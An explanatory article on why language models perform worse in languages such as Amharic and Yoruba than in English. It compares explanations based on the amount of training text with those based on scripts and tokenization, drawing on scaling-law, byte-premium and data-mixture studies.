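# Why language models do worse in some languages: training data and familiar writing systems as explanations

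## What are the two explanations, and what does each predict?

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues, and uses this ability to answer questions, translate or write. Models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini work in dozens of languages, but better in some than in others. A model that answers an exam question correctly in English may miss the same question in Yoruba, spoken in Nigeria and Benin, or in Amharic, spoken in Ethiopia. In September 2026, sixty organisations, including Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, committed to narrowing this gap within five years. The announcement, the Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026), gives an estimate of 3.4 billion speakers of languages that current models underrepresent.

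People usually explain the gap by saying either that the model was trained on too little text in the weaker language or that it is badly prepared for the language's written form. Both explanations depend on what happens to text before it reaches the model.

### From text to tokens

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of building a model. The developer gathers text, much of it from the web, and the model repeatedly guesses the next piece of a passage. After each batch of guesses, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the correct pieces more probable. Later stages, called fine-tuning, use far less text and shape how the model behaves. Camara (2026), in *Inherited Weights*, argues that fine-tuning leaves a model's vocabulary and knowledge largely unchanged, and that most models in use outside the United States and China are fine-tuned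 descendants of a few pretrained families. If so, when pretraining leaves those families weak in a language, most of the products people use will be weak in it too.

Computers store text as bytes, numbers from 0 to 255, and the dominant standard for turning characters into bytes is UTF-8. An English letter takes one byte, an Arabic letter two and a Chinese character three. *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models*, a survey by Shani, Reif and colleagues (2026), points out that in Devanagari, the script of Hindi, what a reader sees as one written unit may consist of a consonant and several attached signs, with the consonant and each sign taking three bytes. The same content can therefore take up more storage in one language than in another, even before a model processes it. Researchers call this ratio the byte premium.

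A tokenizer then groups the bytes into tokens, the units the model processes, using a fixed list called its vocabulary, which the developer compiles before training the model. The usual method is byte-pair encoding, which Silfverström (2026) describes in a company blog post, *The Nordic token tax*. It starts with the smallest units, finds the two that most often appear next to each other in a large sample of text, adds the pair to the list as a new unit, and repeats until the list is full. Silfverström starts from letters, but most current tokenizers start from bytes, because 256 byte values can represent any text, whereas a list with one entry for every character in use would need about 130,000 entries before adding any words.

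Frequent words become single tokens, while rare words remain split into several. In GPT-6.1's vocabulary of about 200,000 entries, *meeting* is a single token, but its Swedish translation, *mötet*, splits into *mö* and *tet*.

Words in scripts with multi-byte characters usually take more merges to become single tokens. ሰላም (*selam*), a common Amharic greeting, has three characters and nine bytes, so a tokenizer that has learned no merges for Ethiopic, the script of Amharic, splits it into nine tokens. All three characters begin with the same two bytes. Merging that pair reduces the count to six, though the new token is only two thirds of a character and means nothing by itself. Three more merges give one token per character, and another two give one token for the word, making six merges in all. A five-letter English word needs at most four. The larger problem is that the tokenizer learns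 merges only for the most frequent pairs in its training sample, so if the sample holds little Ethiopic text, it will learn few Ethiopic merges.

Fertility is the average number of tokens a tokenizer produces per word. A language's tokenization premium is its fertility divided by that of English under the same tokenizer. Words are an awkward unit for this comparison because some languages, such as Japanese, don't put spaces between them. *TokLens* (2026) reports that the tokenizer of GPT-2, a 2019 model, produces 56 times as many tokens per word in Japanese as in English, while newer tokenizers such as those of Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 produce less than four times as many. The ratio of 56 probably depends a good deal on how the Japanese text is divided into words.

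Parallel text avoids the problem. It has the same content in several languages, as in translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, so one can compare the total number of tokens each language needs for the same passage. Churchill and Skiena (2026), in *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*, describe the premium this way, comparing sentences with their translations. The two methods agree when a translation has as many words as the original, but they can differ widely when it does not. Suppose a sentence takes ten words in English at 1.3 tokens each, or 13 tokens, and five words in a language with long compound words at three tokens each, or 15 tokens. The premium is 2.3 by fertility and 1.15 by parallel text, and a user charged per token would pay 1.15 times as much for the sentence in the second language.

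The same sentence can take far more tokens in one language than in another. *The Tokenizer Tax* (2026), from CLEAR, a research group concerned with fairness between languages in AI, gives a sentence that takes 13 tokens in English, 26 in Malayalam, a language of southern India with its own script, and 78 in Amharic. Languages that share the Latin alphabet with English can also need more tokens. In an explainer from the University of New Mexico, GPT-4's tokenizer uses 13 tokens for a request for a train ticket to Tokyo in English and 19 in French, where it splits *voudrais* into *v*, *oud* and *rais*. GPT-5's tokenizer, which has a vocabulary of 200,019 entries instead of 100,277, needs 15 for the French.

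The table below compares such figures. They come from different texts and tokenizers, so only the large differences can be trusted.

| Language | Script | Tokens relative to English | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | Latin | about 1.5 (GPT-4) | University of New Mexico, one sentence |
| Swedish | Latin | 1.32 to 1.68 | Silfverström, 3,000 sentences, twelve models of 2026 |
| Finnish | Latin | up to 2 | Silfverström, same sentences |
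| Indigenous languages of South America | Latin | 1.6 to 2.7 | Camara, 27 articles of the Universal Declaration |
| Malayalam | Malayalam | 2 | CLEAR, one sentence |
| Amharic | Ethiopic | 6 | CLEAR, same sentence |
| Amharic | Ethiopic | 6.8 to 10 | Camara, tokenizers of 2023 and 2024 |

Some tokenizers replace anything outside their vocabulary with a single "unknown" token, so a text that the model cannot read at all may have a low token count. Camara corrects for this. In the other measurements, Amharic's premium has been falling as vocabularies grow, but it remains well above any in the Latin-script rows.

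### The gap in performance

A high token count makes a language expensive to use. Whether the model also understands the language less well is a separate question, which researchers usually test with translated exams. For example, Global-MMLU extends MMLU, a set of exam questions, to 42 languages. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* reports results on it as a percentage of the same model's English score, which removes the model's general strength from the comparison.

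For African languages the gap has been large. *The Token Tax* (2025) compared English with 17 African languages, Amharic among them, on five MMLU subjects:

| Models of 2025 | English score minus African-language score, Global Facts |
|---|---|
| Without a reasoning stage | about 25 points |
| Reasoning models | 12 to 14 points |

Global Facts was the hardest of the five subjects. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, did 8 to 12 points better than the others on African languages across subjects, and they stayed strong in English. The two groups of models may differ in other ways, so reasoning may not explain all of the improvement. Newer models have since replaced these, and the gap in the same languages may well be smaller now. No comparable exam exists for most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages.

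### Too little text

The first explanation is data availability, meaning how much text in a language was, or could have been, in a model's pretraining data. A model learns words, constructions and facts by encountering them repeatedly, so a verb form that appears a million times affects its parameters far more than one that appears twice. On this account, a model is poor at Yoruba because its training data contained very little Yoruba text, just as it is poor at the history of a small village because the data contained very little about it.

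The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* is a good example of the training-data argument. English accounts for nearly half of the world's web addresses, while languages of low- and middle-income countries have a small share of the web even where they have hundreds of millions of speakers. The post concludes that models will be less accurate in those languages, and that the remedy is more text and local capacity to develop AI. The imbalance is real, but a chart comparing speakers with web addresses doesn't show how much of the accuracy gap it causes. Web addresses are also only a proxy for training data, since developers filter what they collect and rarely publish how much of each language they kept.

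The data explanation also has to account for text in other languages, because training on one language can improve a model in another, an effect researchers call cross-lingual transfer. A model may therefore do better in a language with little text if it has also trained on related languages. An amount of text that is enough for Galician, which is closely related to Portuguese and Spanish, may not be enough for Basque, which has no known relatives.

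### An unfamiliar written form

The second explanation is orthographic familiarity, meaning how well a model's training and tokenizer have prepared it for the written form a language appears in. *Tokenization is Killing our Multilingual LLM Dream*, an essay on Hugging Face, makes the claim in its strongest form: "when you have a good representation, you don't need as much data." If that is right, a model can perform quite differently in two languages with equal amounts of training text, because it learns more from each sentence in one of them.

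An unfamiliar writing system could hurt performance in a few ways. Developers train a model on a fixed number of tokens, so a language that needs six tokens where English needs one fits a sixth as much content into the same share of the training tokens. The tokens may also be harder to learn from. Shani and colleagues note that byte-pair encoding can split a character, so that unrelated characters share tokens merely because they share bytes, while meaningful parts of words disappear. And a model that has learned a lot about Barack Obama from English text encounters the same spelling in a Yoruba news story, but in an Amharic one the name is ባራክ ኦባማ, which shares no tokens with the English name.

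These mechanisms involve different things, and it helps to separate three components of familiarity.

*Script exposure* is the amount of training text written in a given script, in any language. It is very large for Yoruba, which shares the Latin alphabet with English, Spanish and hundreds of other languages. Amharic has little script exposure because only Amharic, Tigrinya and a few other languages use the Ethiopic script, and none of them has much text online.

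*Written-form exposure* is the amount of text in a given language and script that the model was trained on. Hindi speakers, for example, write in Devanagari and also, especially in messages, in Latin letters, so a model may have been trained on a lot of Hindi in one script and little in the other. Shani and colleagues give Simplified and Traditional Chinese as another case in which the same content appears in several written variants, leaving the model with less training on each.

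*Token sharing* is how much two languages use the same tokens. A common script makes sharing possible but does not guarantee it. Spanish and English both have the word *hospital*, for example. Yoruba also uses the Latin alphabet, but it includes the letters *ẹ*, *ọ* and *ṣ*, which take three bytes each in UTF-8, and most of its words do not resemble English words. It therefore shares fewer tokens with English than the alphabet alone would suggest.

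Two findings indicate that a language's written form can help it benefit from text in other languages. Asturian, a small Romance language of northern Spain, is absent from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. CLEAR found that it still benefits from its Latin alphabet and from relatives such as Italian, according to IT之家's *新研究称AI模型使用成本受不同语种影响，Token消耗量最高可相差17倍* (2026), a Chinese news item on the study. Camara built a vocabulary from Portuguese that gave 11 of 13 Latin-script languages of the Global South a lower token premium than every global tokenizer tested. For Guarani and Quechua, which are unrelated to Portuguese, the reduction was about 24%. But both findings concern the number of tokens, and neither shows that a model understands Asturian or Guarani any better.

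Script exposure and written-form exposure are themselves amounts of data, and this is the source of most of the difficulty in telling the explanations apart. Imagine a grid with a row for every language and a column for every script, and in each box the amount of pretraining text, *x*(language, script). Then:

- written-form exposure is the single box, *x*(language, script);
- the amount of text in a language is the total of its row;
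- script exposure is the total of a column.

For Hindi in Latin letters, the amounts of training text in Hindi, in Latin script, and in Hindi written in Latin script are very different. When a language uses only one script, all its text is in that script, so "the model has seen too little Amharic" and "the model has seen too little Amharic in its usual written form" mean the same thing. If no other language uses the script either, the total amount of text in the script is also the same as the total for the language. Token sharing is the only component that is not simply an amount of text, and even it depends on the sample the developer used to build the vocabulary.

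### What each explanation predicts

Sorting languages by amount of text and by script gives four cells. The predictions are for each explanation acting alone.

| | Latin script | Another script |
|---|---|---|
| **Much text** | **Spanish.** Data: strong. Orthography: strong. | **Japanese.** Data: as strong as Spanish. Orthography: somewhat weaker than Spanish. |
| **Little text** | **Yoruba.** Data: weak. Orthography: better than Amharic, worse than Spanish. | **Amharic.** Data: as weak as Yoruba. Orthography: weakest of the four. |

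Comparing Spanish with Amharic cannot show which explanation is true, because both predict that models will do well in Spanish and poorly in Amharic.

Japanese is a more useful test, but good scores in it would refute only the crude version of the orthographic explanation, in which "unfamiliar" means "not Latin" and models should be seriously weak in Japanese. A more careful version predicts a modest deficit at most. Models are trained on a lot of Japanese, and Chinese text adds exposure to many of the same characters, so script exposure and written-form exposure are both high. Any deficit would come from the lack of tokens in common with English and Spanish, and might appear in knowledge that the model acquired mainly from English.

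If only the amount of text matters, a model trained on equal amounts of Yoruba and Amharic should do equally well in both. If a familiar writing system matters too, the model should do better in Yoruba, because it was also trained on other languages that use the Latin alphabet. This is hard to test because two real languages hardly ever have the same amount of text. Yoruba and Amharic also differ in grammar, in which languages they are related to, and in the topics people write about in them.

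Both explanations can also be true, in which case the pattern across the cells gives some evidence of how they combine. If scarce data and an unfamiliar writing system each lower a model's score by a fixed number of points, Yoruba's lead over Amharic should be about the same size as Spanish's lead over Japanese. The claim that a good representation reduces the need for data instead implies that an awkward written form should lower scores most where text is scarce, so Yoruba's lead over Amharic should be larger.

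Nearly all of the world's unfamiliar scripts are in the fourth cell, little text in another script. Part of the reason is historical. Many scripts, such as Ethiopic and N'Ko (a West African alphabet from 1949), serve one language or a handful, often in countries whose languages have little presence on the web. The rest of the reason follows from what "familiar" means. A script becomes familiar to a model through text in that script, so a language with abundant text in its own script, such as Japanese, makes that script familiar. Scarce text leads to low exposure and to few merges in the vocabulary, so the amount of text affects most of what makes up orthographic familiarity. Statisticians call two possible causes confounded when they vary together in this way, so that the data cannot show which of them produces an effect.

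The shortage of contrasting cases affects actual studies. *The Token Tax* includes Amharic in its overall accuracy figures but excludes it from one statistical analysis, on the grounds that it has too little in common with the other languages. That decision is reasonable, but it removes the language that would have provided the most evidence about script. A language with a lot of text and an unfamiliar written form would be even more useful. In the grid of languages and scripts, such a case would be a nearly empty box in a row with a large total, such as a widely used language in a script its speakers seldom use for it.

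## How much does the amount of training text matter?

If models are weak in a language because they trained on too little of it, adding text should help, and it should help most in the languages with the least text. Experiments support both predictions. But the amount of text in a language is hard to measure, partly because the usual units depend on the language's script. The benefit of a given amount also depends on what else the model trains on.

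### Why each extra page helps less

The most common words and constructions of a language appear in almost any sample of it, so a model learns them early. Further text mostly repeats what the model already predicts well, and new items, such as a rare verb form or the name of a small town, appear less and less often. Prediction error therefore falls quickly at first and then slowly.

Researchers summarise this with a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of text it trains on. The error, called loss, is high when the model gives a low probability to the text that actually comes next. The usual form is:

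*L* = *E* + *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain even with a model of unlimited size and unlimited training text, since nobody can predict language perfectly. Researchers find the other values by fitting the formula to the results of many training runs. The formula is called a power law because its second and third terms shrink as powers of *N* and *D*.

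Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, ran 774 training experiments on models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters, the largest multilingual study of this kind at the time. For models trained only on English, their data term (the third one) is about 3,800 / *D*^0.41, or roughly 0.78 at one billion tokens, 0.30 at ten billion and 0.12 at a hundred billion. Going from one billion to ten billion tokens therefore cuts the loss by almost 0.5, while adding another ninety billion cuts it by less than 0.2. Each doubling of the text shrinks the term by about a quarter.

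Languages are at very different points on this curve. The web collection that Longpre and colleagues used has 2.8 trillion tokens of English, 7.9 billion of Hindi and 770 million of Swahili. Another billion tokens would more than double the Swahili text but make no visible difference to English.

Longpre and colleagues describe the curves for the six languages they fitted as nearly parallel, which suggests that models learn from text in much the same way whatever the language. The individual numbers are less trustworthy. The fitted exponent β ranges from 0.26 for Swahili to 0.64 for French, but changing the tokenizer's vocabulary from English to multilingual raises the exponent for English alone from 0.41 to 0.63. The Swahili fit also puts *E* at zero, which would mean that a large enough model with enough text could predict Swahili perfectly. These exponents are therefore poor evidence that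 some languages inherently need more text than others.

### When the text runs out

A developer who runs out of Swahili can train on the same Swahili again. This helps, but less each time. Longpre and colleagues handle it by replacing *D* with an effective amount of text. If a language has *U* unique tokens and the model trains on *D* tokens of it, repeats included, the effective amount is:

- *D*, as long as *D* is no larger than *U*;
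- *U* × [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(*D*/*U* − 1))) / λ], once *D* is larger than *U*.

The first pass over the text counts in full, and λ sets how fast the value of further passes fades. If λ is 0.25, a value chosen only for illustration, four passes are worth about 3.1 times as much as one, and ten passes about 4.6 times. More passes can never be worth more than five times as much as one, because the formula has a ceiling at *U* × (1 + 1/λ).

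Because of the ceiling, computing power cannot make up for missing text indefinitely. The curves for Hindi and Swahili show that after many passes through the same text, further training brings less improvement than the ordinary law predicts. English has so much text that a developer can spend the same computing budget entirely on new pages.

### Help from other languages

The other remedy is text in a different language. In the full version of the formula, the effective amount of text for a target language is its own text plus everyone else's, at a discount:

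*D*(effective) = *S*(target) + τ₁ *S*(language 1) + τ₂ *S*(language 2) + … + τ(other) *S*(all other languages)

*S* is the repetition-adjusted amount from the previous formula. Each τ is a transfer weight, which measures how much a token in that language helps with the target language, relative to a token in the target language itself. A weight of 0.1 would mean that ten tokens of Spanish help with Galician as much as one token of Galician. If a shared script helps, τ should be larger for languages that share the target's script.

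To measure transfer between pairs of languages, Longpre and colleagues trained models of two billion parameters on an even mixture of two languages and compared them with models trained on the target language alone. If the second language makes no difference, the bilingual model needs twice as many tokens to reach the same loss, because only half of them are in the target language. The transfer score is therefore:

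score = 2 − (tokens the bilingual model needs / tokens the monolingual model needs)

A positive score means that the second language helped, and a negative score means that it hurt. The mean score was −0.23 for pairs that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that do not. By the formula, a score of −0.23 means that the bilingual model needed about 12% more text in the target language than the monolingual one, and −0.39 means about 20% more. On average, a shared script reduced the interference between two languages but did not produce a net gain.

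Some pairs did gain, including Spanish and Portuguese, Swedish and Norwegian, and Indonesian and Malay. The languages in each of these pairs are closely related and also share a script. Longpre and colleagues report that script and language family have separate effects, that the effect of script is stronger, and suggest that shared tokens are a main reason. But languages with a common script also tend to share borrowed words and a region, which a label for family does not capture. The team also measured fewer than 100 of the 1,444 pairs directly. They estimated the rest from experiments that needed less compute, in which they fine-tuned a multilingual model on one language at a time.

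A language with little text can still benefit from multilingual training, even though languages interfere with one another on average. In another experiment, Longpre and colleagues compared models trained from scratch on one language with models that first trained on more than 400 languages and then continued in that one. The multilingual start gave lower loss until the models had trained on a further 144 billion to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Reaching even the lower figure would take 18 passes over the collection's Hindi text and 187 over its Swahili text. Nearly every language in the world has far too little text to reach the point where training from scratch gives lower loss.

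### A gigabyte is not a fixed amount of language

All of this assumes that we can measure how much text a language has. Developers usually count tokens or bytes. Token counts depend on the tokenizer, and a language whose words the tokenizer splits into many tokens appears to have more text than it does. Byte counts avoid that problem but depend on the script.

*A Bit of a Problem* (Arnett, Chang and Bergen, 2024) uses parallel translations to calculate byte premiums for 1,155 languages. A byte premium is the ratio between the numbers of bytes two languages need for the same text. Burmese needs 5.10 times as many bytes as English, and Georgian needs 4.34 times as many, so a gigabyte of Georgian holds about as much content as 230 megabytes of English.

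The premium depends on how many bytes each character takes and on how many characters the language needs. Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026), in *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, give average lengths for the same sentences in three languages. Dividing a billion bytes by each length gives the number of sentences in a gigabyte:

| Language | Bytes per sentence | Sentences in one gigabyte | Byte premium relative to German |
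|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 124 | 8.1 million | 0.78 |
| German | 159 | 6.3 million | 1 |
| Bengali | 356 | 2.8 million | 2.24 |

Chinese and Bengali characters each take three bytes, but a sentence is about 40 characters long in Chinese and about 120 in Bengali. A Bengali text would have to be 2.9 gigabytes to match the content of one gigabyte of Chinese.

The correction can change which of two languages has more training text. The training data of Meister and colleagues has 353 megabytes of German and 326 of Chinese, but at the sentence lengths above, that is about 2.2 million sentences of German and 2.6 million of Chinese.

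Comparing training text by file size can make a shortage of data look like an effect of script. A gigabyte of Bengali holds less than half as much content as a gigabyte of German. If a researcher trains one model on each and the Bengali model does worse, part of the gap comes from having less content to learn from.

Bits per byte, a common measure of performance, has the same weakness. It is a model's prediction error on a text, in bits, divided by the text's length in bytes. If a model has an error of 200 bits on the same sentence in Chinese and in Bengali, it scores 1.61 bits per byte in Chinese and 0.56 in Bengali, and seems almost three times as good in Bengali. Meister and colleagues recommend also reporting bits per sentence on parallel text. The two measures always agree within one language, so the problem arises only in comparisons between languages.

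It is less clear how much the correction improves predictions. In a test by Arnett and colleagues, data shares adjusted for the byte premium predicted multilingual models' benchmark scores somewhat better than the reported shares did, but the difference was small enough to be chance (p = 0.13).

### What the count leaves out

Even with a corrected count, we know little about what the text is. Developers who collect web pages use a program to classify them by language, and they remove duplicates and pages that look like spam or machine-generated filler. Each step is more error-prone for a small language. A program trained on few examples of a language can easily mistake a neighbouring language for it or miss pages that are really in it.

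How much text seems to exist in a language depends on how people look for it. In *Goldfish*, Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2024) gathered text in 350 languages, partly from collections made for particular languages, and kept at most a gigabyte per language. For 106 languages, they still had more text than FineWeb2, a much larger multilingual web collection. They think this is partly because automatic language identification is unreliable for web text in small languages.

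The text may also cover a very narrow range of subjects. For *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023) compiled text in 1,572 languages. They found at least 100,000 tokens for 1,329 of them, largely because of Bible translations, but at least 1.5 million tokens for only 252. A model trained only on scripture in a language would learn little that helps it with a news article in that language.

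Misidentified pages also cause errors in the other direction. Meister and colleagues warn that languages they did not choose to include may have entered their training data under the wrong label or in pages that switch between languages. Training data may therefore contain some text in languages described as "unseen", meaning those the developer did not deliberately include.

Finally, the text a model trains on differs from the text in the collection. The software that Meister and colleagues used to cut documents into training sequences discarded between 30% and 44% of the text, and it discarded more from some languages than from others. With a tokenizer built from English alone, Tamil's share of the text used for training was 41% below its share of the collection.

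### Amount or share?

Multilingual models are trained on very unequal amounts of text in different languages. XGLM, a model from Meta with 4.5 billion parameters, was trained on 71 gigabytes of Norwegian and 0.01 gigabytes of Quechua, though Quechua has more native speakers. BLOOM, from an international research collaboration, was trained on 1.61 terabytes of data, including 0.07 megabytes of Akan, or about four bytes in every hundred million. Akan is a language of Ghana with about eight million native speakers.

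These models, now several years old, prompted Chang and colleagues to train separate small models for each of the 350 languages in *Goldfish*. The largest had 125 million parameters and trained for ten passes on the equivalent of up to a gigabyte of English text, corrected for the byte premium (the difference in how many bytes languages need to express the same content). Each language had its own tokenizer. The team measured how well each model predicted the second half of a sentence from the first.

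The small model did better than all four multilingual models, which had 4.5 to 10 billion parameters, on 98 of 204 test languages. Even bigram models beat XGLM in 24 of 102 languages and BLOOM in 20 of 46. A bigram model predicts each token only from the one before it, using a table of how often the two occur together.

For the smallest languages, the obvious explanation is the amount of text. Every Goldfish model trained on the equivalent of at least five megabytes, about seventy times the amount of Akan text BLOOM trained on, even before correcting for the byte premium. The comparison is more informative in the 73 languages where the Goldfish models reached their limit of one gigabyte, because XGLM had no such limit and trained on far more text in languages such as Norwegian. If only the absolute amount mattered, XGLM should have been well ahead, but the Goldfish models had a slightly better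 average perplexity (another measure of prediction error, where lower is better), at 76.9 against 78.6.

The likely reason is that a language's share of the training matters as well as its absolute amount. All the languages in a multilingual model use the same parameters, so an adjustment that improves one language can make another worse. A language with a tiny share gets few adjustments in its favour. The results for a larger version of XGLM fit this account. It covers only 30 languages, so it can give each one more of its training, and it beat the Goldfish models in 28 of them. But the Goldfish comparisons don't isolate the effect of share, because the models also differ in tokenizer, number of passes and amount of text, and the larger XGLM has more parameters as well as fewer languages.

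Better prediction also does not amount to general ability. On a four-choice reading-comprehension test, the Goldfish models averaged 28%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The small multilingual models in the same comparison averaged between 23% and 29%.

### Changing the mixture

A cleaner test keeps a language's own text the same and changes the other text in the training data. The 2023 study of 252 languages did this with more than 10,000 models of up to 45 million parameters. Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues later ran experiments on larger models, with 1.1 and 3 billion parameters, in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025). The table shows what each experiment changed.

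| Experiment | What changes | What stays the same | Does the script change too? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | Text added in ten other languages | Text and tokenizer of the target language | Yes, and similar languages are more likely to share the target's script |
| Foroutan and colleagues, fixed total | English share, from 0% to 100% | 100 billion tokens in all | Yes: more Latin-script English, less of everything else |
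| Same, fixed multilingual text | English added on top | 90 billion tokens in other languages | Yes: more Latin-script text |
| Same, choice of main language | English, Russian or both | Share given to the main language or languages | Yes: language and script change together |
| Same, number of languages | 25 to 400 languages | 40 billion tokens of English out of 100 billion | Yes: new languages bring new scripts |

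Chang and colleagues started with between one million and one billion tokens in the target language, then added as many as a billion tokens, split equally among ten other languages. They expressed each result as the amount of target-language text that would have had the same effect. For languages with a million tokens, adding 100 million tokens of similar languages had the same effect as 33% more target-language text. The same amount of text in dissimilar languages was equivalent to 22% more. In the earlier formula, the transfer weight was about 0.003, so it took about 300 tokens of similar languages to replace one token of the target language.

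For languages with a billion tokens of text, adding a billion tokens of other languages hurt performance as much as deleting 63% of the target-language text, or 88% in the smallest models. Since the target text and its tokenizer stayed the same, the loss must come from mixing in the other languages. This is evidence that a language's share of the training data matters, which Goldfish could not quite show, but it covers only very small models, which soon run out of capacity.

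The same experiment suggests that transfer may not happen mainly through shared tokens. Similarity in grammar accounted for 24.2% of the variation in how much a language with little training text benefited, and adding vocabulary overlap and geographical distance raised this to only 26.4%. Longpre and colleagues, however, found that script was the best predictor of transfer. The two findings do not directly conflict, because Chang and colleagues measured overlap in tokens without testing script separately. They also gave every target language its own tokenizer, which removes one of the usual disadvantages of an unfamiliar script. Their measure of grammar may also reflect how closely related the languages are in general. Still, if a shared script helped mainly by providing common tokens, vocabulary overlap should have explained more of the variation.

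In the larger models, a language's share of the training text seems less important in itself. In the first experiment by Foroutan and colleagues, the total stayed at 100 billion tokens while English's share grew. Loss in the other languages stayed about level until English reached 40%, and rose from 50% onwards. In the second, they kept 90 billion tokens of other languages and added English on top. English could then reach 60% of the total without harming the other languages. Their combined share had fallen from 100% to 40%, but their amount had not changed.

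So a drop in a language's share of the training text did damage when it also meant less text in that language, or, in the experiments of Chang and colleagues, when the model was small. Adding English text to a large model's training data does not necessarily weaken its Swahili, though replacing Swahili text with English eventually does. These results are averages over many languages, so an individual language could still have gained or lost. The effect on practical ability is also uncertain, because scores on multilingual benchmarks did not fall even in the first experiment, where loss got worse.

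The comparison between English and Russian comes closest to testing whether script matters. Foroutan and colleagues trained models on a group of mostly Slavic languages and on a group of languages written in Cyrillic, with English, Russian or both as the main language. When the main language made up no more than half of the training data, English and Russian helped about equally, although English is not closely related to any of these languages and uses a different script from most of them. Russian was slightly better only when the main language made up 60% or more, which left very little text in the other languages. Using both English and Russian gave the best results.

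This suggests that a familiar script and a close relative matter most where a language has little text of its own, as we would expect if good representation reduces the need for data. But Ukrainian both shares a script with Russian and is closely related to it, so the experiment doesn't show which one helped. Other languages in the two groups could better separate the two effects. Kazakh and Kyrgyz share a script with Russian but are unrelated to it, while Polish and Czech are related to Russian but use the Latin alphabet. The main results are averages over each group, so they don't separate these languages from the rest.

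In the last experiment, which concerns quality, Foroutan and colleagues increased the number of languages from 25 to 400 in two ways. They either kept each language's natural share of the available text or used temperature sampling, which boosts small languages by making the shares less unequal. At their setting, a language with a thousandth as much text as another gets about an eighth as much of the training.

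When languages kept their natural shares of the training text, going from 25 to 400 languages left the loss in English unchanged at 2.678. When the shares were flattened to give small languages more weight, English loss rose from 2.675 to 2.707, even though the amount of English was the same, and the loss in other languages rose by up to 0.1. Foroutan and colleagues attribute the trouble with adding many languages partly to a "curse of data quality", because increasing the share of the smallest languages also increases the share of the noisiest text.

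That is plausible, but flattening the shares has other effects. It takes text away from larger languages, and when the team held those languages' text constant, the penalty shrank. It also repeats the small languages' text more often, which should help little under the scaling law. Isolating the effect of quality would require replacing one language's bad pages with good ones in the same script, while keeping the number of tokens and passes the same.

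## Does cutting text into more tokens explain the gap?

A model might do worse in an unfamiliar script because the text is split into more tokens. The characters usually take more bytes, and the tokenizer has learned few merges for them, so a fixed number of training tokens holds less content and gives the model less to learn from.

Although this explanation is supposed to be about writing systems, its simplest version comes down to a shortage of data. The model does badly because it trained on fewer sentences, and a developer could fix that by adding text. In a stronger version, the model would do worse even with the same sentences, because short fragments are harder to learn from. Testing the stronger version requires changing the tokenizer while keeping the text the same.

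### From bytes to tokens

Extra bytes don't always become extra tokens. An ordinary tokenizer can merge them if it has learned the necessary merges. For example, six merges turn the nine bytes of ሰላም into one token. A model that works directly on bytes, such as ByT5, doesn't merge them, so its tokenization premium equals the byte premium.

A tokenizer can lack merges for a language because that language made up only a small share of its training sample. Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025) removed this cause in *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*. They trained about 7,000 tokenizers for 97 languages, using the same amount of text and the same range of vocabulary sizes for each language. Each tokenizer was trained on a single language, so no languages shared a vocabulary. The number of tokens needed for the same translated sentences still varied widely across languages.

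Script was not the main reason for high token counts. Three of the seven languages with the highest counts, Cebuano, Luxembourgish and Maltese, use the Latin alphabet. The other four were Burmese, Khmer, Japanese and Mandarin Chinese. Adjusting the amount of training text for each language's byte premium made no measurable difference (p = 0.54). How often a language uses spaces was a better predictor, accounting for about 16% of the variation. Most tokenizers never merge across a space, so a language that writes many short words needs at least about one token for each. The differences between languages shrank when Arnett and colleagues allowed merges across spaces, and also when they chose a suitable vocabulary size for each language.

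Script matters much more for commercial tokenizers, which serve many languages with one vocabulary. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) measured 11 tokenizers on translations of the same sentences into 19 African languages. The table gives the average premium over English for some of them.

| Tokenizer | Latin script | Ethiopic script | N'Ko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 2.2 | 9.3 | 8.8 |
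| Llama 4 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 8.9 |
| GPT-5 | 1.8 | 7.1 | 8.9 |
| Gemma 4 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 8.7 |
| Qwen 3 | 2.2 | 4.9 | 6.0 |

The premium for Ethiopic fell by about two thirds between Llama 3.1 and Llama 4. Meta had enlarged the vocabulary from 128,000 entries to about 200,000 and trained on far more multilingual text. So a script's premium depends on how well a model's vocabulary covers it. Ethiopic has a high premium in GPT-5 and a fairly low one in Gemma 4, while N'Ko has a high premium in nearly every model because almost no vocabulary covers it.

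Somide describes these ratios as the extra tokens that speakers need for "the same meaning", but calculates them from tokens per word, so they depend partly on where people put spaces. Under GPT-5's tokenizer, Zulu has a ratio of 2.26 and Sesotho 1.40, although both are Bantu languages written in the Latin alphabet. Part of the difference comes from spelling conventions, since what is written as one word in Zulu is often written as several in Sesotho.

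### Less content for the same number of tokens

When a tokenizer cuts a language into more tokens, a fixed number of training tokens covers less text in that language. To measure how large this effect can be, Meister and colleagues trained some tokenizers without any text in certain languages, then trained models on the usual number of tokens. In all 30 languages they could check, leaving a language out of the tokenizer's training reduced the amount of text in that language that the model trained on, typically by 18%.

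Text split into more tokens also costs more to process, though probably less than *The Token Tax* suggests. The paper estimates that doubling the number of tokens quadruples the cost of training, because a model's attention mechanism compares tokens in pairs. But developers normally cut training text into sequences of a fixed length, so twice as many tokens make twice as many sequences, at roughly twice the cost.

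It is less clear that the missing content explains poor performance. *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?* (Arnett and Bergen, 2024) compared agglutinative and fusional languages. Agglutinative languages, such as Turkish, build long words from many parts with one meaning each, while in fusional languages a single ending may carry several meanings. Among 1,989 small models trained on matching numbers of tokens, performance was worse for agglutinative languages. The gap was no longer statistically significant in the Goldfish models, which were trained on amounts of text corrected for the byte premium. Their average perplexity was 144 for agglutinative languages and 133 for fusional ones.

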